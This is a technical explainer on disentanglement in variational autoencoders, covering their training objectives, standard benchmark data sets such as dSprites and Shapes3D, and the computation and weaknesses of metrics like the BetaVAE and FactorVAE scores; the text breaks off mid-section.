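# How far disentanglement metrics for variational autoencoders can be trusted

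## What disentanglement means in a variational autoencoder

A disentanglement metric scores, usually from 0 to 1, how well a learned encoding of data separates the quantities that produced the data. Researchers mostly apply these metrics to variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that compress each data point, typically an image, into a short vector of numbers and then rebuild the image from that vector. In a disentangled encoding, one number in the vector might track only an object's size and another only its horizontal position. A person could then read these properties directly from the vector, or change one of them in the image without changing the others. If every number depends on both size and position, the encoding is entangled, even though it may hold the same information.

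### Factors, latent dimensions and the training objective

Disentanglement assumes that data arise in two steps. First, nature or a computer program sets the values of a few underlying quantities, called factors. Then it produces an observation from them. A program generated the images in dSprites, a standard artificial test set, this way, by picking a shape, a scale, a rotation and a position and drawing the result in white on black. For ordinary photographs and videos, this process is only an assumption. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption that a few meaningful quantities explain an observation made of thousands of pixels.

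Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, built the VAE around this process. A decoder network models the second step, turning a vector $z$ into a probability distribution over images $x$. An encoder network works in the opposite direction, taking an image and outputting a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent dimension (each coordinate $z_j$ of the vector). During training, the model adds random noise, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the noisy vector. After training, most researchers drop the noise and use the vector of means as the image's representation, and most metrics evaluate that vector.

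The two networks train together to maximise, on average over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's, and $p(z)$ the prior, normally a standard normal distribution with independent dimensions. The first term rewards reconstruction: it is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, so it acts as a penalty on encodings that stray from the prior. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model, which is usually too expensive to compute directly.

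With normal distributions, the KL penalty is $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$. A latent dimension adds nothing to the penalty if its mean $\mu_j$ is 0 and its standard deviation $\sigma_j$ is 1 for every image, but then it gives the decoder no information. To transmit information, the encoder has to spread out the means or shrink the standard deviations, and both raise the penalty. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the KL penalty as a limit on capacity, an upper bound on how much information the latent dimensions can transmit per image.

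This objective has no term for factors, so it is not obvious why a VAE should disentangle them. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The standard VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, while a model with the KL penalty multiplied by 150 used two. The researchers hypothesized that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction, and so are worth encoding with different precision. The encoder's noise has a separate level for each latent dimension and is uncorrelated across dimensions, so the encoder can give two factors different precision only by placing them in different dimensions.

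They tested part of this on dSprites, with a simplified model that received the true factors and a slowly rising limit on how much information it could encode. Below 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model encoded only position. It added scale at around 6 nats, then shape and rotation, and all of these factors were visible in the reconstructions at 23.8 nats. This supports the claim about unequal contributions, but it is little evidence that a model would find the right axes by itself, since this one received each factor in its own channel.

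### Six variants of the objective

Most models that researchers score are VAEs with a changed penalty. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. The right value depends heavily on the data. They used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. The larger penalty tightens the bottleneck, so reconstructions lose fine detail. Burgess and colleagues proposed AnnealedVAE, which replaces the KL penalty with $\gamma\,|D_{\mathrm{KL}}-C|$ and raises the target capacity $C$ during training, so that the model can encode one factor after another and still end with good reconstructions.

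The next two variants come from taking the KL penalty apart. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that, averaged over the data, it equals

$$I(x;z) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole data set. The first part measures how much the vector reveals about the image. The second, the total correlation, measures how strongly the latent dimensions depend on one another. The third keeps each dimension close to its prior. β-VAE raises the price of all three, including the information that reconstruction needs. β-TCVAE, the model of Chen and colleagues, multiplies only the total correlation by β and estimates it from small batches of data.

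*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) independently introduced FactorVAE, which adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE penalty. This is mathematically the same objective as β-TCVAE's, with β equal to 1 + γ. But FactorVAE estimates the total correlation differently, by training an extra network, a discriminator, to distinguish genuine latent vectors from vectors whose coordinates come from different images.

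*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduces two models, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, with a penalty that pushes the covariance matrix of the latent dimensions towards the identity matrix. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the noisy samples. Kumar and colleagues recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are more latent dimensions than factors, because DIP-VAE-I keeps every dimension active and may split one factor across several.

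β-VAE, FactorVAE and the plain VAE are all special cases of a single loss given in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026). The loss has three settings, β, γ and C. It reduces to the β-VAE loss when γ and C are zero, to the FactorVAE loss when β is 1 and C is zero, and to the plain VAE loss when β is 1 and both γ and C are zero.

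The penalty cannot serve as the score, because latent dimensions can be independent without being disentangled. Rotating two independent standard normal dimensions, one for width and one for height, by 45 degrees gives two dimensions that are still independent, but each mixes width and height. Higgins and colleagues make the same objection to classical methods such as principal component analysis, whose directions need not line up with the factors. Kim and Mnih give the extreme case of an encoder that ignores the image and always outputs the prior. Its total correlation is zero, but its representation is useless.

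Training also applies its penalty to noisy samples of the latent code, while people later use the means. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of the samples but substantially raised that of the means. Likelihood is no better a guide to disentanglement, since β-VAE's objective gives up some likelihood to encourage disentanglement. Disentanglement therefore has to be measured separately, which requires deciding what to measure.

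### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, name three properties of a disentangled representation. A representation is modular if each latent dimension carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor is encoded in only a few latent dimensions, ideally one. It is explicit if a simple procedure, such as a linear model, can recover each factor's value from it.

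Suppose the images show an object that varies in size $s$ and angle $\theta$. Four possible representations separate the properties:

| Representation | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(s,\ \theta)$ | yes | yes | yes, by linear regression |
| $(s,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$ | yes | no | yes, by a linear classifier if the angle takes a fixed set of values |
| $(s+\theta,\ s-\theta)$ | no | no | yes, by linear regression |
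| $(s,\ 0)$ | yes | yes, for size | no, the angle is missing |

The standard argument against insisting on compactness uses an angle encoded as its sine and cosine. A single number would put 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale, although the images are almost identical, while the sine and cosine place them close together on a circle. Training a VAE also favours the circle, because the noise makes nearby vectors easy to confuse, and this harms reconstruction least when nearby vectors represent similar images. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) found that several latent dimensions of a model trained on rendered images of a teapot resembled sines and cosines of the viewing angle.

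Ridgeway and Mozer therefore drop compactness from their definition of disentanglement. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, add that facial expression or the sounds of speech are unlikely to fit on a single axis. Chen and colleagues disagree, seeing no need for a second latent dimension to carry information about a factor that one already captures reliably. Each position suits some uses. Someone who wants one slider per property will care about compactness, but someone who only wants to remove an unwanted factor can delete two dimensions as easily as one.

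Explicitness also depends on which model is used to predict the factors from the representation. If the angle takes eight values, a linear classifier can separate any one of them from the other seven when they are encoded on a circle, but it cannot pick out a middle value when they are encoded on a line. Linear regression works better with the line. The choice of predictor can reverse a ranking. In the teapot experiment, Eastwood and Williams compared the prediction errors of a VAE and InfoGAN, another kind of generative model. With linear regression, the errors were 0.37 for the VAE and 0.23 for InfoGAN. With random forests, which can follow curved relationships, they were 0.09 and 0.13.

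One of these properties can also improve while another worsens in a trained model. On images of video-game characters, Ridgeway and Mozer found that raising β made β-VAE's representation more modular but less explicit. A single disentanglement score would have to leave out one of these changes or average the two.

### Different names and no agreed definition

Eastwood and Williams independently arrived at the same three properties but named them differently: disentanglement for modularity, completeness for compactness, and informativeness for explicitness. Their metric is called DCI, after the initials. Because they used "disentanglement" for modularity, a "disentanglement score" may refer to the general idea or to modularity alone, and readers have to check which.

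Papers sometimes use the same terms with different meanings. *L-VAE* (2025) defines explicitness as the ability to recover the input from the representation, whereas Ridgeway and Mozer define it as the ability to recover the factors. *L-VAE* also describes modularity as whether changing a factor affects only a single dimension, which is closer to compactness. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) keeps the older meanings and describes the three properties as commonly agreed on.

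Researchers agree more on that list than on the definition. Kim and Mnih want a change in one latent dimension to correspond to a change in exactly one factor. Locatello and colleagues state the usual intuition as a change in one factor changing one part of the representation. If "part" means a single latent dimension, these definitions differ, because the sine–cosine code satisfies the first but not the second. Carbonneau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no definition was unanimously accepted, and *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) still finds no consensus. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) uses tools from abstract algebra to study whether one definition implies another.

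### Unsupervised models, supervised metrics

Papers call these VAEs unsupervised because they train on images without factor values, but the standard metrics for scoring them are supervised. To score β-VAE, Higgins and colleagues fix one factor, such as scale, generate pairs of images that share its value and differ in everything else, and test whether a classifier can tell from the latent vectors which factor they fixed. This requires a simulator, or at least a set of images with known factor values. Other metrics start from a table of how strongly each factor is related to each latent dimension, which also requires the factor values. Carbonneau and colleagues left label-free scores, which use only the model and unlabelled data, out of their review because so few existed.

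Anyone who trains one of these models soon runs into the difference when choosing β. Higgins and colleagues explain that the best value depends on the data set and the network architecture and cannot be learned directly in training. They suggest choosing it either by computing the metric on data with some labels or by looking at the output. People usually do the latter with a latent traversal, changing one latent dimension at a time and watching how the reconstruction changes. Kim and Mnih considered this too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms, but in 2018 they knew of no other viable option for data without factor values. Locatello and colleagues proved that the true factors cannot be identified from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data.

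These scores require data whose factors are already known, although a method for discovering factors is most useful when they are unknown. Kim and Mnih recognized this when they proposed their own supervised metric, and defended it as a gold standard against which researchers could later check label-free scores. Supervised scoring is still common. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard protocol as computing a metric on a synthetic benchmark with known factors and treating a high value as evidence that the encoder has recovered them. A high score on dSprites is evidence about a network trained on dSprites. Drawing the same conclusion about a network trained on medical scans requires assuming that the method behaves similarly on very different images, which the dSprites score cannot test.

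Real data may not have a single correct list of factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) lists as a limitation that its method, like most earlier ones, assumes the target factors are known, when those in real data may be unknown or far more complicated. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sensors recording a circuit in which current flows through a resistor. An engineer could describe the circuit's state by temperature, resistance, current and voltage, but only two of these can vary freely, because temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A representation that holds all four is correct, and so is one that holds only temperature and current. Someone has to choose between these lists before a supervised metric can be computed.

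## Choosing test data with known factors

The choice of test images can affect a supervised metric's score more than the choice of model. Kim and Mnih scored β-VAE and FactorVAE with their own metric on dSprites and on Shapes3D, a set of simple coloured scenes. The best β-VAE reached 0.81 on dSprites and the best FactorVAE reached 0.89, while both reached 1.00 on Shapes3D.

### The eight sets in the largest benchmark

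Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets. In the table, azimuth is the viewing angle around an object and elevation is the camera's angle above it.

| Data set | Factors (number of values) | Images | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 | rendered |
| Color-dSprites | same five | 737,280 combinations, random colour | rendered |
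| Noisy-dSprites | same five | 737,280 combinations, random noise | rendered |
| Scream-dSprites | same five | 737,280 combinations, random background | rendered over pieces of a painting |
| Cars3D | car model (183), azimuth (24), elevation (4) | 17,568 | rendered |
| SmallNORB | category (5), toy within category (10), elevation (9), azimuth (18), lighting (6) | 48,600 | photographed |
| Shapes3D | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 | rendered |
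| MPI3D | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 1,036,800 | photographed |

An earlier version of the study used seven of these sets. Bachem and Locatello list all of them except MPI3D in the accompanying code library, *disentanglement_lib*.

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe their dataset, *dSprites*, as a "unit test" for unsupervised models. They drew every combination of factor values once, added no noise, and chose the smallest steps between values that still gave different images. Orientation is the problematic factor because a square looks the same after a quarter-turn and an ellipse after a half-turn. The recorded angle can therefore change a lot while the image hardly changes, so no encoder can fully recover the angle of those shapes.

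The three variants of dSprites keep its five factors and add variation that those factors don't describe. For Color-dSprites, Locatello and colleagues multiply each colour channel by a random number between 0.5 and 1 every time they draw an image. For Noisy-dSprites, they fill the background with random noise. For Scream-dSprites, they use a random patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as the background, shift its colours, and invert the pixels that the shape covers. Their models' reconstructions left out the noise in Noisy-dSprites but lost the shape in Scream-dSprites. If the representation has lost the shape too, a low score for that factor reflects missing information rather than entanglement. Locatello and colleagues recommend experiments on several data sets of varying difficulty.

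The Shapes3D images show an object in a room. Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, give orientation as 15 values between −30 and 30, and Google's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) explains that this is the rotation of the camera. Cars3D has only three factors, and one of them, the car model, has 183 values with no natural order. To encode the car model, a single latent dimension would have to put all 183 values in some order.

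### Photographs with known factors

Factor values can be known for photographs as well as synthetic images. SmallNORB and MPI3D consist of photographs, and their factors are known because the researchers controlled the scene.

*THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (Huang and LeCun, 2005) describes 50 toys that two cameras photographed under six lighting conditions, from nine elevations and 18 azimuths. This gives 48,600 pairs of images, and the usual count includes only one image from each pair. According to NYU's project page, *NORB*, the toys are all of uniform colour. They sit centred on plain backgrounds, so the pictures are much simpler than ordinary photographs.

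Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues built a closed platform for MPI3D with three cameras at different heights, three lights and a turntable for the background (*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, 2019). A robotic arm holds a 3D-printed object and moves each of its two joints through 180 degrees in 40 steps. The objects have rotational symmetries, as the square in dSprites does, but the arm never turns them about a symmetry axis, so both joint angles remain visible. The researchers also rendered the whole set twice, once simply and once realistically, to study whether models and settings carry over from simulation to photographs.

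Two counts in the paper do not match the image totals. It lists MPI3D as having four shapes but names six, and only six gives 1,036,800 images. It also gives 199 car models for Cars3D, but 17,568 images at 24 azimuths and four elevations correspond to 183. Its comparison of data sets marks SmallNORB as not real-world, although the images are photographs of physical toys.

### Complete grids of independent factors

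Photographed or rendered, the sets share a structure that ordinary data lack. Every combination of factor values occurs, and it occurs equally often. If factor $f_k$ has $n_k$ values, an image drawn at random has any given combination with probability

$$p(f_1,\dots,f_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}$$

so knowing one factor gives no information about the others. In ordinary photographs of people, grey hair goes with age and many combinations are rare or absent.

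Some metrics depend on this structure directly. Kim and Mnih's metric holds one factor fixed while the others vary, and they warn that this may be impossible when the data do not cover every combination of factor values. They consider the metric unsuitable for factors that depend on one another. They also call their definition of disentanglement simplistic because it allows no correlations or hierarchies among factors.

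Even SmallNORB fits that definition poorly. Its labels number the toys from 0 to 9 within each category, but truck number 3 and animal number 3 have nothing else in common, so the number identifies a toy only when the category is known. Merging category and toy number into one factor with 50 values would remove the arbitrary numbering but hide the distinction between trucks and animals. It would also change any score averaged over factors, because the toy's identity would count for one factor in four instead of two in five.

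### Colour as one factor or three

The same problem arises with colour, which a designer can describe in several reasonable ways. Suppose only an object's colour changes, and three encoders store it differently. One uses a single code number for each named colour. Another uses three latent dimensions for the amounts of red, green and blue. The last uses three for hue, saturation and brightness. Their modularity and compactness depend on which list of factors the designer wrote down:

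| Representation | Factor list: colour | Factor list: red, green, blue | Factor list: hue, saturation, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| one code number | modular and compact | compact only | compact only |
| red, green, blue | modular only | modular and compact | neither |
| hue, saturation, brightness | modular only | neither | modular and compact |

Nothing about the images or the encoders differs between the columns. The red–green–blue encoder is perfect under one list and entangled under another.

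The standard test sets treat colour differently. In MPI3D, object colour is one factor with six values: red, green, blue, white, olive and brown. Splitting it into red, green and blue channels would give factors that aren't independent. For example, red and green are both at full strength only in white, where blue is too. Shapes3D has three colour factors, but each is the hue of a different surface. A model that captured these hues perfectly and nothing else could score half marks on a metric that averages over all six Shapes3D factors.

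Tonnaer classifies the hues in Shapes3D as cyclic, like orientation in dSprites. An encoder that places hue on a circle needs two latent dimensions, like the sine and cosine of an angle, so its representation is less compact.

Color-dSprites varies the three colour channels independently but does not count colour as a factor. An encoder that gave each channel its own latent dimension would therefore not score higher on a supervised metric for doing so. Matthey and colleagues list colour as a sixth factor of the original dSprites, but its only value is white. Most researchers count five factors, because one that never changes cannot be disentangled from the others.

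A score therefore measures agreement with a particular list of factors. Two scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same list, even when the images are identical.

### Pixel distances that already follow the factors

Disentanglement may also be easier on the standard sets than on other data. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, argue that VAEs appear to disentangle these sets largely because the labelled factors happen to match the way the training loss compares images.

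Their argument starts from the effect of the encoder's noise, which leads a VAE to place images close together if they are similar according to the reconstruction loss. Michlo and colleagues call the loss between two images their perceived distance. With the usual mean squared error over $N$ pixel values, it is

$$d(x^{(a)},x^{(b)})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x^{(a)}_i-x^{(b)}_i\big)^2$$

They compared this pixel distance with distance along each factor, measured as the number of steps between two values. For every pair of values, they averaged the pixel distance between images that differed only in that factor. In the standard sets, the two distances often rose together. The small steps in dSprites encourage this, since a shape that moves slightly still covers most of the same pixels. Cars3D fits the pattern less well, because ordering its factor values by pixel distance puts some of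 them in the wrong order. The researchers think this may explain its generally lower scores.

Michlo and colleagues then measured distances inside β-VAEs trained on Cars3D. The distances between latent means, between the encoder's distributions and between reconstructions all resembled the pixel distances. This supports the claim that the model copies the geometry of the pixels, but it does not fully explain disentanglement. As they acknowledge, rotating the latent space mixes its dimensions without changing any distance between means. Something else must align the factors with separate dimensions, and one candidate is the differing noise levels that Burgess and colleagues described.

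The size of the pixel distance also suggests which factors a model will learn first. Michlo and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs of images for each factor, and another 50,000 random pairs from each set:

| Data set | Random pair | Factor with the largest mean distance | Factor with the smallest mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.0754 | vertical position, 0.0584 | orientation, 0.0172 |
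| Shapes3D | 0.2432 | wall hue, 0.1122 | orientation, 0.0116 |
| Cars3D | 0.0519 | azimuth, 0.0355 | elevation, 0.0174 |
| SmallNORB | 0.0535 | lighting, 0.0531 | elevation, 0.0034 |

In dSprites, the two positions have the largest distances, followed by scale, shape and orientation. Burgess and colleagues' model encoded the factors in the same order as its capacity grew. The ranking also fits Kim and Mnih's results, in which models did poorly on shape and orientation in dSprites and on shape and scale in Shapes3D, all of which change few pixels. However, Kim and Mnih did not report trouble with orientation in Shapes3D, where it has the smallest distance of all the factors.

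In SmallNORB, changing the lighting alters an image about as much as replacing it with a random one, and nearly five times as much as changing the toy's category. A VAE with little capacity would likely encode lighting first, even if its user only cared about category. Anyone choosing a test set can measure in advance how much each factor changes the images, because this doesn't require a trained model.

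Michlo and colleagues also argue that the factors are natural axes for a VAE because images that differ in only one factor are closer together than random pairs. This evidence is weak, because such images share all the other factors and so should be closer than a random pair under almost any list of factors. The data set that the researchers built to make VAEs fail shows the same difference in distance.

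### A data set built to break the match

Each image in that data set, XYSquares, shows three squares, one red, one green and one blue, on a black background of 64 by 64 pixels. Each square is 8 pixels wide and can take eight positions in each direction. The horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares are the six factors, each with eight values, which gives 262,144 images. A person could easily describe the images with these factors.

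The grid positions do not overlap, so when a square moves, 64 pixel values drop from one to zero and 64 others rise from zero to one. The image has 12,288 values across its three colour channels, so the pixel distance is 128/12,288, or about 0.0104, whether the square has moved one position or seven. Random pairs have a mean distance of 0.0308, about three times as much, because usually all three squares have moved. The pixel loss depends on whether a square has moved, not how far, so it does not push the VAE to put the positions in order.

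Michlo and colleagues trained β-VAE and Ada-GVAE on XYSquares and on the four sets in the table above. Ada-GVAE has some supervision because it trains on pairs of images that share some factors, so the researchers reasoned that if it failed, fully unsupervised models would probably fail too. They tried eight values of β and two latent vector sizes, for a total of 160 runs. They scored the results with the modularity part of DCI and with the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the two latent dimensions that are most informative about each factor.

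The scores appear in plots, not as exact numbers. Both models scored far lower on XYSquares than on the standard sets, even at their best settings. Changing one latent dimension at a time had no clear effect on any single square, so the low scores were correct. Each setting was run only once, which is weak evidence for models whose results vary with the random seed, but two further experiments support the same conclusion.

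In one experiment, the researchers kept eight values per factor but reduced the spacing between grid positions from 8 pixels to 1. Neighbouring squares then overlapped, and the pixel distance between two images grew with how far the square moved, over at least part of the range. Across five repeats of each setting, both models' scores improved as the spacing shrank. The models still had difficulty when neighbouring squares overlapped by only one pixel, because the squares overlapped in few pairs of images.

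The other experiment left the images alone and changed the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\hat{x})=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x,\hat{x})+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(\text{blur}(x),\text{blur}(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and α is $63^2$. The blur averages each colour channel over a window of 63 by 63 pixels, which is wide enough for blurred squares on opposite sides of the image to overlap. Nearby squares overlap more, so the loss now reflects how far a square has moved. The loss keeps the ordinary term because the decoder still has to produce sharp squares. MIG and DCI rose substantially for both models, again over five repeats.

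The experiments make a good case that the match between loss and factors matters, but they do not show that the KL penalty is unimportant. Michlo and colleagues say that it enables the process by making the encoder's distributions overlap. XYSquares is an extreme case. Real objects usually move smoothly, and small movements leave many pixels unchanged, so some of the match in the standard datasets probably exists in real images too. But the researchers could fix the loss only because they knew that position was the factor they wanted. Someone with unlabelled scans would not know which blur, if any, to add.

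A high score on dSprites can be accurate even when the disentanglement owes much to the small steps between factor values and the use of a pixel loss. The same method may do badly on images where the factor of interest changes few pixels, or where the pixels don't change gradually from one factor value to the next.

### Sequences and labels from language models

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that addresses some of these limits by using sequences instead of single images. Four of its six data sets are video, one is audio and one contains real air-quality measurements. Some factors stay constant within a sequence and others change. In the video version of Shapes3D, the three hues and the shape stay constant while scale and orientation change, according to *msd_3dshapes* on Hugging Face.

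The benchmark lets a factor occupy several latent dimensions, so an encoder that stores colour in three channels can still pass. It still covers little real data. Three of the four video sets are adapted from dSprites and Shapes3D and keep most of those sets' factors.

For videos without labels, Barami and colleagues use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to generate a list of factors, such as hair colour or lighting, and the possible values of each. The models can also label which factors changed after someone alters the latent vector, which otherwise requires a classifier trained on labelled data. This could extend supervised metrics to unlabelled videos. The list would still be only one possible choice of factors, though, since a different model or prompt might split colour differently.

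Several of the benchmark's metrics swap part of the latent vector between two sequences and check that only the intended factor changes. Barami and colleagues leave these metrics out for time series such as the air-quality data, because it is hard to say what a weather record should look like after someone has swapped its month.

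## Computing the standard metrics

Locatello and colleagues scored every model in their benchmark with seven supervised metrics, all computed from the encoder's means. Each model has ten latent dimensions. BetaVAE, FactorVAE and the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) hold a factor fixed and measure how the latent dimensions respond. The mutual information gap (MIG), Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP), Modularity and DCI start from a table of how strongly each factor is related to each latent dimension (the factor–latent table) and reduce it to one number.

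BetaVAE and FactorVAE are also the names of models from the same papers. Carbonneau and colleagues call the metrics Z-diff and Z-min Variance instead.

### The BetaVAE metric

If one latent dimension holds an object's scale and nothing else, two images with the same scale have the same value in that dimension, however much they differ otherwise. Higgins and colleagues built their metric on this idea. In the benchmark, the procedure has five steps:

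1. Pick a factor at random and fix it at a random value.
2. Draw two batches of 64 images that share this value and vary randomly in every other factor.
3. Encode the images, pair each image in one batch with one in the other, and take the absolute difference between their means in each latent dimension.
4. Average these differences over the 64 pairs. The result is a vector of ten numbers, labelled with the factor from step 1.
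5. Repeat until there are 10,000 labelled vectors for training and 5,000 for testing, then train a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to name the fixed factor from the vector.

Entry $j$ of the vector in step 4 is

$$u_j=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{l=1}^{64}\big|\mu_j(x_l)-\mu_j(x'_l)\big|$$

where $x_l$ and $x'_l$ are the two images in a pair. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the test vectors. With $K$ factors, random guessing is right $1/K$ of the time, so a useless representation scores about 0.2 on dSprites, not 0. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the chance level can be used to rescale the score.

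Each vector requires 128 images, so one evaluation draws 1.92 million. That is more than twice the number in dSprites, so many images appear repeatedly. A few thousand labelled photographs would hardly be enough for such an evaluation.

### A perfect score with one factor missing

Kim and Mnih found that a representation can score 100% on this metric even when it has disentangled only $K-1$ of the $K$ factors, because the classifier can identify the last one by elimination.

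Suppose the factors are horizontal position, vertical position and orientation, and the representation holds only the two positions, one in each of two latent dimensions. If positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random positions differ by 1/3 on average. The vectors then look like this:

| Fixed factor | $u_1$ (horizontal) | $u_2$ (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| horizontal position | 0 | about 1/3 |
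| vertical position | about 1/3 | 0 |
| orientation | about 1/3 | about 1/3 |

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum for each factor and picks the factor with the highest sum. It could use $\tfrac16-u_1$ for horizontal position, $\tfrac16-u_2$ for vertical position and 0 for orientation. The first sum is highest in the first row and the second sum in the second row. In the last row both are negative, so the classifier picks orientation. Averaging over 64 pairs makes this reliable, because the average typically differs from 1/3 by only about 0.03.

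Kim and Mnih show a trained model that behaves this way. They left shape out of the factor list when scoring a β-VAE on dSprites. The model used three latent dimensions for the two positions and scale but ignored orientation, and it still scored 100%.

The trick works for only one missing factor. If two are missing, their vectors look alike and the classifier can only guess between them, so the best possible accuracy on five factors is 80%. But a user who sees 100% cannot tell whether the representation holds every factor or lacks one.

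The score also depends on choices unrelated to the representation, such as batch size. Chen and colleagues computed it with different batch sizes for 20 trained VAEs. Larger batches raised the scores, brought them closer together and changed the models' ranking. The scores probably rose because averaging over more pairs reduces random variation in the vectors, which lets the classifier use smaller differences.

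The score also depends on how the classifier is trained. Kim and Mnih followed the original paper in using gradient descent, and the score kept rising with more iterations. They stopped at 10,000 because one evaluation took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. Locatello and colleagues use logistic regression from the Scikit-learn library with its default settings, which removes some of the arbitrary choices, but the batch size still has to be chosen.

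### FactorVAE's majority vote

Kim and Mnih's own metric replaces the linear classifier with a count. The benchmark version works as follows:

1. Encode 10,000 random images, compute the variance of each latent dimension, and drop any dimension whose variance is below 0.05.
2. Fix a random factor at a random value and encode a batch of 64 images that share it.
3. Compute the variance of each remaining dimension within the batch and divide it by that dimension's variance from step 1.
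4. Record which dimension has the smallest result, together with the fixed factor. This pair is one vote.
5. Collect 10,000 votes for training and 5,000 for testing.

If $V_{jk}$ is the number of training votes in which dimension $j$ had the smallest variance while factor $k$ was fixed, the classifier assigns dimension $j$ to the factor

$$C(j)=\arg\max_k V_{jk}$$

The score is again the accuracy on the test votes. The division in step 3 keeps a dimension from being chosen merely because its values cover a small range. The metric requires no optimisation, and an evaluation with 800 votes took Kim and Mnih only a few seconds. They also found their metric much less sensitive to its settings than the BetaVAE metric.

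The majority vote closes the loophole because the classifier sees only the index of one dimension. In the model that encoded both positions and scale but not orientation, no dimension stays constant when orientation is fixed, so the smallest variance falls on one of the three dimensions more or less by chance. The majority vote has already assigned each of these dimensions to the factor it encodes, so the classifier gets orientation wrong. With four equally frequent factors, the score is about 75%.

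This depends on dropping the unused dimensions first. Suppose the same model has ten latent dimensions and seven are nearly constant. After the division in step 3, their tiny fluctuations look as large as those of the other dimensions. If every dimension is equally likely to have the smallest variance when orientation is fixed, seven in ten of those votes go to an unused dimension. The unused dimensions rarely have the smallest variance when another factor is fixed, so the classifier correctly labels these votes as orientation. The score rises from 75% to 92.5% even though the model does not encode orientation.

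The cut-off cannot remove an active dimension that encodes something outside the factor list, such as the random colour in Color-dSprites, so that dimension can still receive votes for a missing factor.

The vote also ignores how much the winning dimension varies. Rotate two independent factors with equal variance by 30 degrees, so that each latent dimension is a mixture of both:

$$z_1=0.87f_1+0.5f_2,\qquad z_2=-0.5f_1+0.87f_2$$

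Fixing $f_1$ leaves 25% of the variance in $z_1$ and 75% in $z_2$. Fixing $f_2$ does the reverse. The dimension with the smaller variance always identifies the fixed factor, so this entangled representation scores 100%. It also scores 100% on the BetaVAE metric, because the average difference is always smaller in $z_1$ when $f_1$ is fixed and in $z_2$ when $f_2$ is fixed. The two dimensions become hard to tell apart only when the rotation is near 45 degrees.

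### The Interventional Robustness Score

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) proposed a metric that measures how far a latent dimension moves. It fixes one factor, changes all the others, and records the largest effect on the dimension. The metric is interventional, meaning that the researcher sets the factors directly rather than observing which values occur together.

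On a complete grid without noise, such as dSprites, the calculation for latent dimension $j$ and factor $i$ is simple:

1. Group the images by their value of factor $i$.
2. In each group, compute the average of $z_j$ and find the image whose $z_j$ lies farthest from it.
3. Average these largest distances over the groups.
4. Divide by the largest distance between any image's $z_j$ and the average over the whole data set, and subtract the result from 1.

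In symbols,

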